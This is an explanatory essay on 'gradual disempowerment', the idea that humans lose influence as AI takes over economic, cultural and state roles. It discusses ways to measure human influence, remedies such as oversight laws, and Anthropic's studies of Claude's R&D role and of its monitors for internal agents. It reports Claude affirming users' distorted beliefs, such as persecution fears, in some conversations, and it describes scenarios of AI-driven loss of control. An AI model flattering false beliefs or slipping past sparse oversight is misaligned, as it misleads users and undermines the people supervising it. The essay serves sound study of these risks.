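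But if robots were still poor at physical work, AI-run companies would need people to build, repair and carry things, and by the reasoning of *Gradual Disempowerment* those people would still have leverage. Davidad's years would be irrecoverable only if people could not or would not use that leverage, perhaps because they needed the wages or because AI had persuaded them that nothing was wrong. Mowshowitz's remark about willingness also makes the point of no return partly a prediction about politics, and a crisis sometimes makes people willing to do things they would have refused a year earlier.

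If people regained their influence, it would most likely be through a small group of humans who could still give orders to the AI systems. Members of this group might share power out of conviction, or disagree among themselves and look for allies. When the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, King Juan Carlos inherited most of his powers and helped to establish a democracy, which adopted a constitution in 1978. This example is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because the king was also responding to strikes and protests, and Spain needed its workers. People would have much less hope if nobody could change the AI systems' instructions.

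A war or technical failure that disabled many AI systems could also help, because companies and governments would need people again, at least for a time. People could use that opportunity only if they still knew how to farm, govern and maintain machines. One commenter suggested that small groups could escape by founding colonies in space. Another replied that colonies able to survive without Earth are decades away at best, and that a colony dependent on AI would not have escaped the problem.

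### Comfortable but powerless

Relative disempowerment would leave people comfortable. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes an economic version in which nearly all activity eventually serves AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure for calculations that people can't understand and purposes they don't share. Kulveit and his co-authors consider this an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer use the world's resources for its own ends.

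*Gradual Disempowerment* also cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a civilisation that keeps growing and developing technology while competition removes consciousness from it. He called this a "Disneyland with no children", because all the attractions would be running with nobody there to enjoy them. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a similar case, in which a mining company sells metal to a robot maker, which sells robots back to the mining company. Both companies could be fully automated and keep growing without making anything a person would ever use.

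People without leverage would have little protection if those providing for them changed course. Someone who cares only about human welfare therefore has good reason to worry about losing control, even if people stay comfortable for decades. If their comfort were somehow guaranteed, this reason would disappear, and the remaining disagreement would be about values rather than facts.

Someone who thinks only welfare matters could then call the outcome a success, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would call it a serious loss, much as a competent adult might object to living in an excellent care home they were not allowed to leave. For Ord and Bostrom, the loss also includes everything humanity might have achieved over a very long future. Other philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything. They think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early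 deaths it involves, so it would not be a special catastrophe if a comfortable humanity chose to have fewer children until nobody was left.

If a few humans kept power, whether this counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on what they did with it. One participant in the online discussion argued that it would not, because some humans would still fulfil humanity's potential, though most would be locked out. Another found it undesirable for perhaps one to three people to have so much power and make their values permanent. Ord's definition can support either side, because a small group could force everyone else into a bleak future, creating an unrecoverable dystopia, or could later share its power.

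AI systems might have moral worth. If they were conscious and lived well, a future that belonged to them might be very good, even if humans had little say in it. Wiblin raised this with Duvenaud and suggested that machines might also do what is objectively valuable without human approval. Duvenaud doesn't believe in moral facts independent of what people value, and thinks it would be a strange coincidence if people died out and their wishes came true anyway. Mowshowitz agrees that replacement by AI doesn't have to be a disaster, but thinks a good result would be very hard to achieve, especially if people lose control by accident.

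Duvenaud's main practical argument is that people should keep control so they can decide later what kind of future they want. If they conclude that AI systems deserve most of the universe, they can still hand it over, but if they lose control first, they may never regain it. This argument holds under most moral views. It is weaker if people would make selfish decisions, since conscious AI systems could suffer in the meantime, as farm animals do under human control now.

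He also estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning a world where he can see that almost everything he values has been destroyed. This could happen without everyone dying, for example if people had been forced to become poor digital copies of themselves that never ran. The estimate covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. His reason is that competition normally replaces living things with more competitive ones, or makes them evolve into something unrecognisable.

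Duvenaud told Wiblin that his estimate of the chance of doom would be 5 to 10 per cent if he considered a future full of competing, intelligent beings to be valuable. The remaining danger would be a stable world power that permanently adopted the wrong values. Most of his estimate therefore depends on his low opinion of what would replace us, including his view that it would be doom if his family and most of humanity died, even if the successors were interesting. Two people could agree on every forecast about jobs, states and AI systems, and one could still put the chance of doom ten times higher than the other because they valued the successors differently.

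## Measuring how much influence people still have

If somebody could measure human influence, people who disagree about what a good future looks like could still agree on whether humans are losing it now. Kulveit and his co-authors propose indicators of human influence in the economy, culture and the state. Some data exist for each, but few of them measure exactly what is needed.

| Indicator | Some existing data | What an increase would mean |
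|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, apart from labour and capital | Investment in software, AI companies' revenue | Production needs people less, whoever receives the income |
| Major corporate decisions made mostly by AI | Company surveys, AI developers' usage records | Managers choose less, unless they still set the terms |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Records of automated share trading | Money moves without anyone approving each payment |
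| AI's share of widely consumed content | Samples of web pages and newspapers | Fewer people decide what others read and watch |
| Complexity of legislation | Word counts of published law | People find rules harder to follow and contest |
| AI's role in courts and security forces | Government registers, police figures | Fewer officials can use judgement or refuse an order |

AI's share of GDP is hard to calculate because national accounts divide income mainly between pay and profits, and count what AI earns for a firm as part of its profits. Under the 2025 revision of the international accounting rules, countries should report AI separately within software investment. This will show what firms spend on AI but not what they earn from it. If a delivery company's profit doubles after it installs AI route planning, a statistician has to decide how much of the increase to credit to the software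 and how much to the drivers and vans.

By common estimates, high-frequency trading programs already account for about half of American share trading, and nobody approves each purchase. People still limit how much the programs can lose, so the amount the programs spend matters less than who can change those limits.

Measures of how complex legislation has become are hard to interpret. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center count binding words such as "shall" and "must" in American federal regulations. The total grew from about 400,000 in 1970 to over a million by 2016, before AI drafted any rules, so a further rise would be weak evidence of AI's effect. It might be more useful to test whether ordinary people can work out what a rule requires of them.

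Public registers give some idea of AI's role in government. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to publish theirs. The data are therefore least complete for the armed forces, where automation would remove the people whose refusal to follow orders matters most. Registers also count a chatbot that answers parking questions and a system that assesses benefit claims as one use each.

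Kulveit and his co-authors also want developers to test how well AI can move people emotionally, persuade them or create new ideologies, since most existing tests concern technical subjects. Experiments such as those with championship debaters are a start. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, warns that it is hard to keep the data needed to track AI's impact up to date with the technology.

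### What to compare the figures with

A society has no written instructions to test it against, as an AI system does, and Kulveit and his co-authors concede that they have no outside reference point for many social systems. One possible measure is whether people get the policies they ask for. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried this for the United States in 2014 by comparing surveys on 1,779 policy questions with what the government later did. After they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, average citizens' views made almost no difference. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on most questions, so ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway.

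Researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of policy with public opinion every few years to see whether the gap is growing. But if their findings are right, ordinary people's independent influence is already too close to zero to fall much further. And if AI-made media persuaded people to want whatever the government was doing, policy would match public opinion more closely even as people lost influence.

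Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Turan, Kulveit and others faced a similar difficulty with the Gradual Disempowerment Index they were working on. They wanted to write questions concrete enough for experts and skilled forecasters to answer with probabilities. Without such questions, he said, anyone who disagrees has to write their own paper or come on a podcast. But the index lacks a definition of what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it, which he called a major obstacle.

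One of his own suggestions was to watch for a steep fall in sexually transmitted diseases, which might mean that people had become too isolated to meet, that doctors had made a breakthrough, or that people had found better relationships in virtual worlds. He also expects interested parties to manipulate the measures that matter most. If humans were entitled to a tenth of GDP, for example, hybrids of humans and AI might demand to count as human. The official human share could then stay at a tenth while the money went to machines, or to successors that people had good reason to accept.

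Questions about specific legal changes avoid some of this ambiguity. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a large country will let an AI system own property by 2035, and anyone could check the answer in the country's laws. Such questions would still miss much of what worries Kulveit and his co-authors, because most of the losses they describe could happen without any change in the law.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a way to compare how much power different groups have to shape AI. This could help detect power concentration, but it could miss a loss of power that affected all the groups equally.

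### A manager who approves recommendations

Tracking who signs laws or approves decisions would not reveal a loss of control, because people can keep signing what AI has drafted. Kulveit and his co-authors ask how researchers could distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, but they leave the question open.

Suppose a bank manager approves business loans, and AI summarises each application and recommends a decision. She handles 1,000 applications a month and overrules 5 per cent of the recommendations. Each application takes her ten minutes to read, so reading them all takes about 167 hours, roughly all her working time. The bank then closes nine other branches and sends her 10,000 applications a month. She can now read only about one in ten, and she overrules 1 per cent of the recommendations.

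The loan officer is responsible for ten times as much lending, so AI may seem to have greatly extended her abilities. But she also overrules its recommendations less often, which could mean that they have improved or that she has stopped checking them. The bank could find out by mixing in some deliberately bad recommendations, just as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If she caught 45 of 50 planted errors in the first year and 5 of 50 in the third, she would have lost most of her control. The bank could also have her decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, then check whether her view ever changed the result.

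Some of the skills she loses won't matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, but have lost no power as a result. The manager can safely forget how to calculate a debt ratio by hand, but if she forgets what a bad loan looks like, she can't tell when to overrule the system.

Even if she passes every test, the nine managers at the closed branches have lost their influence, and the bank now needs agreement from one person instead of ten. The argument is about how much institutions depend on people, so the number who could refuse matters at least as much as how attentive she is. She also has little influence if head office writes the AI system's instructions and sets targets that leave her no time to disagree.

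Usage statistics can't yet show how much influence people keep when they hand work to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found automation in 77 per cent of business uses of its AI system Claude through the company's programming interface, and in about half of uses on the Claude.ai website. The January 2026 edition added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude. But a programmer who hands over a whole task and checks the result carefully may have more influence over the finished software than one who works through every line with Claude.

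### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote with Douglas and Duvenaud, measures disempowerment in individuals. The researchers examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

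Conversations seldom reveal what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and explains the illness, which creates that potential even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's beliefs, given to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Usually Claude had endorsed what the user already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this.

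Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of the conversations studied. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written that they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may not return to the chatbot to say so.

Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but this is a lenient test, because random guesses on a four-level scale would come that close at least half the time. Among conversations on which users left feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This is uncertain evidence of a trend, because the researchers don't know whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

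Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train AI on such ratings may therefore reward it for taking over people's judgement, although some users may want to defer.

Software development was the most common subject, at around 40 per cent of conversations, but less than 1 per cent of those conversations showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer can hand most of a job to Claude without coming to believe anything false or acting against their own values, even if the employer soon needs fewer programmers. A study of individuals can therefore show few problems in an occupation where people are losing leverage.

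### Delegated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

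Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The increase is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is doubtful. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. In a separate study of its coding tool, Anthropic checked a model's labels against automatic logs. More than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some code. Logs can confirm that kind of label, but they can't easily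 show who led the work.

Anthropic's figures on supervision are more informative about influence. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitoring system checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, and people looked at around 50 of those. The flagged records were one or two in every thousand, so this system showed people between one in a million and one in two million of all records. Staff also directly supervise the agents they work with, so this figure leaves out much of the human oversight.

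The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* says that an automated Claude reviewer now checks all proposed code changes, but that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems are worth solving. While people make those choices, they can direct the research even if Claude writes nearly all the code. The share of projects that people chose might therefore measure their influence better than the share of tasks that Claude led.

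Outsiders can check very little of this without the company's help. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside companies. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published an investigation based on such evidence. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

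In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how it reached them, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

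### Which measures would give early warning

The human share of national income would probably fall too late to be a useful warning, because by the time the law let AI systems own property or the state stopped protecting human owners, people might be unable to reverse the change. Wages can also hold up until shortly before they collapse. Reported satisfaction could stay high throughout, because people may live well while losing control. Duvenaud compares them to a turkey that takes each daily meal as evidence that the farmer cares about it, when the farmer is fattening it for slaughter.

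Measures of delegation such as Anthropic's would change earlier, but they would rise in a good future as well as a bad one. Testing supervisors with planted errors would give a clearer warning, because it can reveal that they have stopped noticing mistakes while the organisation still employs people who could do the work.

Officials could also track how long it takes people to get an automated decision reversed. For Australians who received Robodebt demands, it took years. If such delays grew, people would be finding it harder to recover what they had lost, even if their losses so far looked small.

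The most useful early measure of public influence over the state would be how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force against its citizens. A fall from thousands to a few dozen would be a warning even if every other indicator looked normal. Governments are unlikely to publish this figure, but outsiders could estimate it from recruitment, budgets and equipment purchases, much as the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates the size of the world's armed forces each year.

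## The proposed remedies: limits on AI, stronger institutions and system-wide alignment

Indicators can show people that they are losing influence, but somebody has to act on the warning. Besides better measurement, Kulveit and his co-authors propose limiting the influence AI gains, strengthening human influence, and learning how to keep a whole society aligned with its members. They think a serious response needs progress on all of these, because losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

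### Limits on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* forecasts a process that begins when institutions come to need people less, and limits on AI would act at that first step. If the law requires a person to approve a decision, the institution still needs that person. The paper lists several kinds of limit, each of which would protect something different.

| Limit | What it would protect | How it could fail |
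|---|---|---|
| Required human oversight | Institutions' need for people who can refuse | People approve decisions without checking them |
| Restrictions on AI owning assets or trading | The share of capital income that reaches people | AI controls assets through companies that people own only on paper |
| Progressive taxes on AI revenue | People's incomes, and some of their jobs | Firms move profits abroad, or a later government keeps the money |
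| Norms against overly autonomous AI | Demand for human work and company | AI-made culture changes the norms |

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes spending some of the tax on subsidies for human work in important sectors, as well as on a basic income. A subsidised nurse keeps her job and her skills, but she has less leverage than a nurse the hospital can't do without, because she depends on the state to continue the subsidy.

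Restrictions on AI systems owning assets might be the easiest of these limits to keep, because they preserve most of the economic benefit. An AI system can manage an investment fund for its human owners without owning any of it. Norms can also last when people value human participation for its own sake. Computers have played chess better than any person since the late 1990s, yet spectators still follow human champions, and tournaments ban computer help. Few buyers care as much whether a person checked their parcel, so a norm requiring human checks there may be harder to keep.

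### Why the authors call them stopgaps

Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule gives up, the stronger the motive to evade it.

A firm might lose 1 million a year because a person must approve each of its trades. If it ignores the rule, it has a one-in-five chance of a 10 million fine, an average cost of 2 million, so obeying is cheaper. If AI then gets faster and waiting for approval costs 5 million a year, obeying is cheaper only if the fine is above 25 million. Legislators would have to keep raising penalties or inspecting more often to keep firms obeying the same rule.

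Similarly, a country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its people may grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and even a small yearly gap eventually leaves it with little of the world's resources. "Gradual Disempowerment" warns that the strongest economies would then belong to the states whose people had the least influence, and argues that limits therefore need international coordination. A country with a large market has some protection, because foreign firms must obey its rules to sell there. Those rules help much less against military competition, because foreign armies don't have to follow them.

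Some costly rules have lasted. The British Parliament restricted child labour in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but owners widely ignored the laws because there were no paid inspectors. Parliament added inspectors in 1833, and the restrictions grew tighter over the following decades. So evasion isn't inevitable when a government is willing to enforce a rule. But better machinery was also making children less useful to mill owners, which lowered the cost of obeying. Better AI would make human approval more expensive every year, so the pessimism in "Gradual Disempowerment" is reasonable for oversight rules, though less so for limits whose cost stays small.

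### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that employers and police forces use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, such as a bank or a ministry, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary skills.

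The provider must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because the bias depends on working conditions as well as design. A software supplier can warn a loan officer not to trust its recommendations blindly, but it can't stop her bank from giving her ten times as many applications to review.

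Enforcement would be difficult too. To prove that bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which often nobody knows. The two lawyers suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Planting errors in some cases would also help, because the bank would know the right answers to those cases.

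These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), an amending regulation came into force six days before that date. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister who spoke for the governments called the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Late technical standards also contributed to the delay.

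The postponement supports the paper's point about competition, but only modestly, because it is a 16-month delay and not a repeal. The same regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Governments therefore delayed an expensive rule and added one that costs most businesses nothing, which is consistent with the stopgap argument. A larger gap in the Act is its exemption for AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where having people who can refuse an order matters most.

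### California's rule on dismissals

California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use it if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system and, on request, describe the worker's data that the system used.

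The law doesn't define "primarily", and the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data the system used. If software recommended dismissing a delivery driver for lateness, a manager could look at the same delivery times and approve the dismissal without learning that a bridge on the route had closed. She would probably decide differently if she asked the driver, but she isn't required to.

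Legislators narrowed the rule before it passed. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft describes a reviewer who had to conduct an "independent investigation". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, promised "independent verification" in a May press release, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, but only "verification" in the August one, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. Newsom had vetoed a wider bill the year before, calling it "overly broad", according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

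The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation took a manager ten hours at $60 an hour, it would cost $600, so an employer would save money by ignoring the law even if it were certain to pay the penalty. Other provisions are stronger. Public prosecutors can seek punitive damages, and an employer shown to have used such a system has to prove that it complied. But a union contract can waive the requirements, and Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions* describes federal efforts to curb state AI rules through legislation, lawsuits and the threat of withholding funds.

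Even if every employer complied, the law would prevent only a small part of the harm predicted in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires a human in the decision to dismiss a worker but lets the employer give the worker's job to AI. A separate California law covers job losses to automation but only requires disclosure. From January 2027, notices of mass layoffs caused by automation must list the jobs affected and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. This could at least give researchers better data on how fast AI is replacing people.

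### Strengthening people's own influence

The second group of remedies accepts that institutions may need people less, and tries to compensate by giving people better ways to steer them deliberately. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes. They don't describe any, but Ireland has tried a more representative one. In 2016 and 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens studied the country's abortion ban and recommended ending it, which voters did in a 2018 referendum. The process worked well but took about a year and a half, which would be slow if AI were changing an industry every few months.

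*Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to a culture that had drifted away from their interests. Parliaments and courts delay decisions, which gives opinion time to settle. Most of AI's persuasive effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded some months later, but a vote held the same evening would have reflected nearly all of it. Neither delay nor any other change in how people vote would help if AI had been shaping what people want for twenty years.

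Requiring AI to produce output that people can understand should help them contest decisions. A letter that showed an Australian welfare recipient how the software had averaged her earnings would have let her spot the mistake. But developers could supply an explanation that is easy to follow and leaves out what determined the result. Limiting AI systems to reasoning that people can follow might also make them slower or less capable, which would renew the pressure to evade the requirement.

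"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a policy goes ahead and get their money back if it doesn't. If traders put the chance of higher wages in 2035 at 62 per cent with a law and 48 per cent without it, voters have a reason to favour the law. The comparison can mislead, since governments might pass the law mainly when the economy is already doing well. Forecasts also don't help people who can see the danger but can't get anyone to act.

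Bargaining tools help people act together. For example, a website could collect thousands of customers' promises to leave a company, which would take effect only once enough people had signed. This would make boycotts much easier to organise, but the customers would still need to have money that the company wanted.

### AI delegates

The most ambitious proposal in this group is for AI delegates that represent people faithfully and are fast enough to keep up with the AI systems replacing people. Douglas thinks such delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers, but not all. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, an online post from May 2025, he imagines them making Coasian bargains. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could always negotiate an end to a harm that cost more than it was worth.

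Suppose the noise from a data centre's cooling fans bothers 1,000 neighbours, each of whom would pay 100 a year for quiet. Together they value quiet at 100,000 a year, more than the 60,000 that quieter fans would cost, but organising them is too much trouble. Their AI delegates could agree in seconds that each neighbour pays 60. If the law gave the neighbours a right to quiet, the company would pay instead. If they had neither that right nor any income, the noisy fans would stay. Delegates remove the trouble of organising, but what people get still depends on the rights and money they have.

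Delegates also require intent alignment, which the paper calls insufficient on its own. This remedy therefore can't start until researchers have largely solved intent alignment. The delegates would then have to be loyal to the person they represent, whereas today's chatbots also follow their provider's principles.

"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't say who would supply such delegates or pay for the computing. If an unemployed man had one modest system and his government ran thousands of better ones, his delegate might come to agree with the government. A public body could give everyone an equally capable delegate, but that body would be an obvious target for control. A government might also require delegates to obey the law before their users, a reasonable-sounding rule that would let it control the delegates by changing the law. To be safe, people would have to set up the scheme while governments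 and companies still needed them.

Critics of the paper cite a similar idea, that AI representatives will act for people, as a reason not to worry. Greenblatt expects owners to have capable AI representatives by default, and he may be right about people with capital. For everyone else, somebody would have to create and defend such representatives as a public service, and the paper's account of the state gives reasons to doubt that the service would last.

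### Aligning the whole system

Kulveit and his co-authors think the other remedies ultimately depend on knowing what people are trying to achieve. They call the missing field "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to maintain human values and agency in complex systems of people, institutions and AI. It would address the drift they think can happen across whole societies even when every part does its job, which no rule about a single company or chatbot can fix.

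The definition doesn't say whose values count when people disagree, how much agency is enough, or how to test whether a society is aligned. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that it lacks a compelling vision of a good future with very capable AI, and that it isn't clear what it means for a huge system to serve individuals who think on a much smaller scale.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. Ecologists know that a clear lake can turn murky when too much fertiliser washes into it and stay murky after the fertiliser falls to its old level, which resembles the paper's concern that humans could lose influence irreversibly. Institutional economists such as Elinor Ostrom have studied how villagers kept shared pastures and irrigation channels going for centuries under rules they made themselves. Ecology can explain why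 a system is stable, but a stable system may not be good for the creatures in it. An AI economy with no place for people might be stable too, so researchers would still need a separate account of what people should want from an AI economy.

Douglas describes the task as aligning civilisation "before it becomes much more powerful and ceases to need us". He argues that people and their civilisation have to influence each other. A healthy democracy needs both a constitution and citizens who want one, and since institutions shape what citizens want, giving individuals more power doesn't solve the whole problem. He knows that aligning people with their civilisation sounds like brainwashing, and he offers no rule for telling good influence from bad.

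### Douglas's research projects

The May 2025 post lists a dozen projects, and Douglas thinks a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. These are among the most developed:

| Project | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with other AI risks | What happens if gradual disempowerment, misaligned AI and coups develop at the same time? | Play out scenarios while varying the speed and strength of each |
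| Robustness of property and other basic rights | When do they break down, and why are they stable now? | Study past breakdowns and build models that don't take the rights for granted |
| Simulated civilisations | Which ideas spread among AI systems, and can groups of them escape bad situations? | Run hundreds of AI agents together and watch what they do |
| Hierarchical agency | How can a whole and its parts both have aims without one crushing the other? | Extend game theory to agents made up of smaller agents |
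| AI that complements people | Can developers build AI that works best with a person? | Create tests of human-AI teams, and better interfaces for them |

The project on other risks matters because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Douglas guesses that putting all advanced AI development in one nationalised laboratory would reduce racing, and so the risk of misaligned AI. It might also make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power against the state.

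The biggest gap in the economic argument is whether the state would go on protecting human owners, and research on property rights would address it. Douglas suggests studying how Britain's aristocracy declined with little bloodshed and how the East India Company came to govern much of India. Simulations take fewer resources, but their agents learned from human writing and have no bodies to feed, so their behaviour would be weak evidence about a real society until someone showed that it predicted something outside the simulation.

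Hierarchical agency is the part closest to ecosystem alignment. Douglas wants a formal explanation of why the American constitution hasn't led to one person holding all the power. He expects the problem to be extremely difficult and guesses that people will have to wait for early, well-aligned AGI to solve it.

In the replies, Greenblatt questioned the last project. He expects full automation to arrive anyway, so AI that works best alongside people would delay it only slightly, and might even speed it up by attracting more investment. Another reader argued that automating 90 per cent of a task can be worth very little if a person still has to handle the rest, which gives firms a strong reason to remove the person. Douglas replied that the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is worth extending because it is especially valuable for getting useful work done. He conceded that he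 could be wrong about how much developers can influence the kind of AI that comes next.

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt doubts most of the popular remedies and prefers narrower ones that he thinks achieve more for the same effort. His objection to complementary AI is strong if the aim is to keep people needed permanently, but even a short delay would be useful if the aim is a few more years in which workers can still strike and voters can still pass laws that are hard to repeal.
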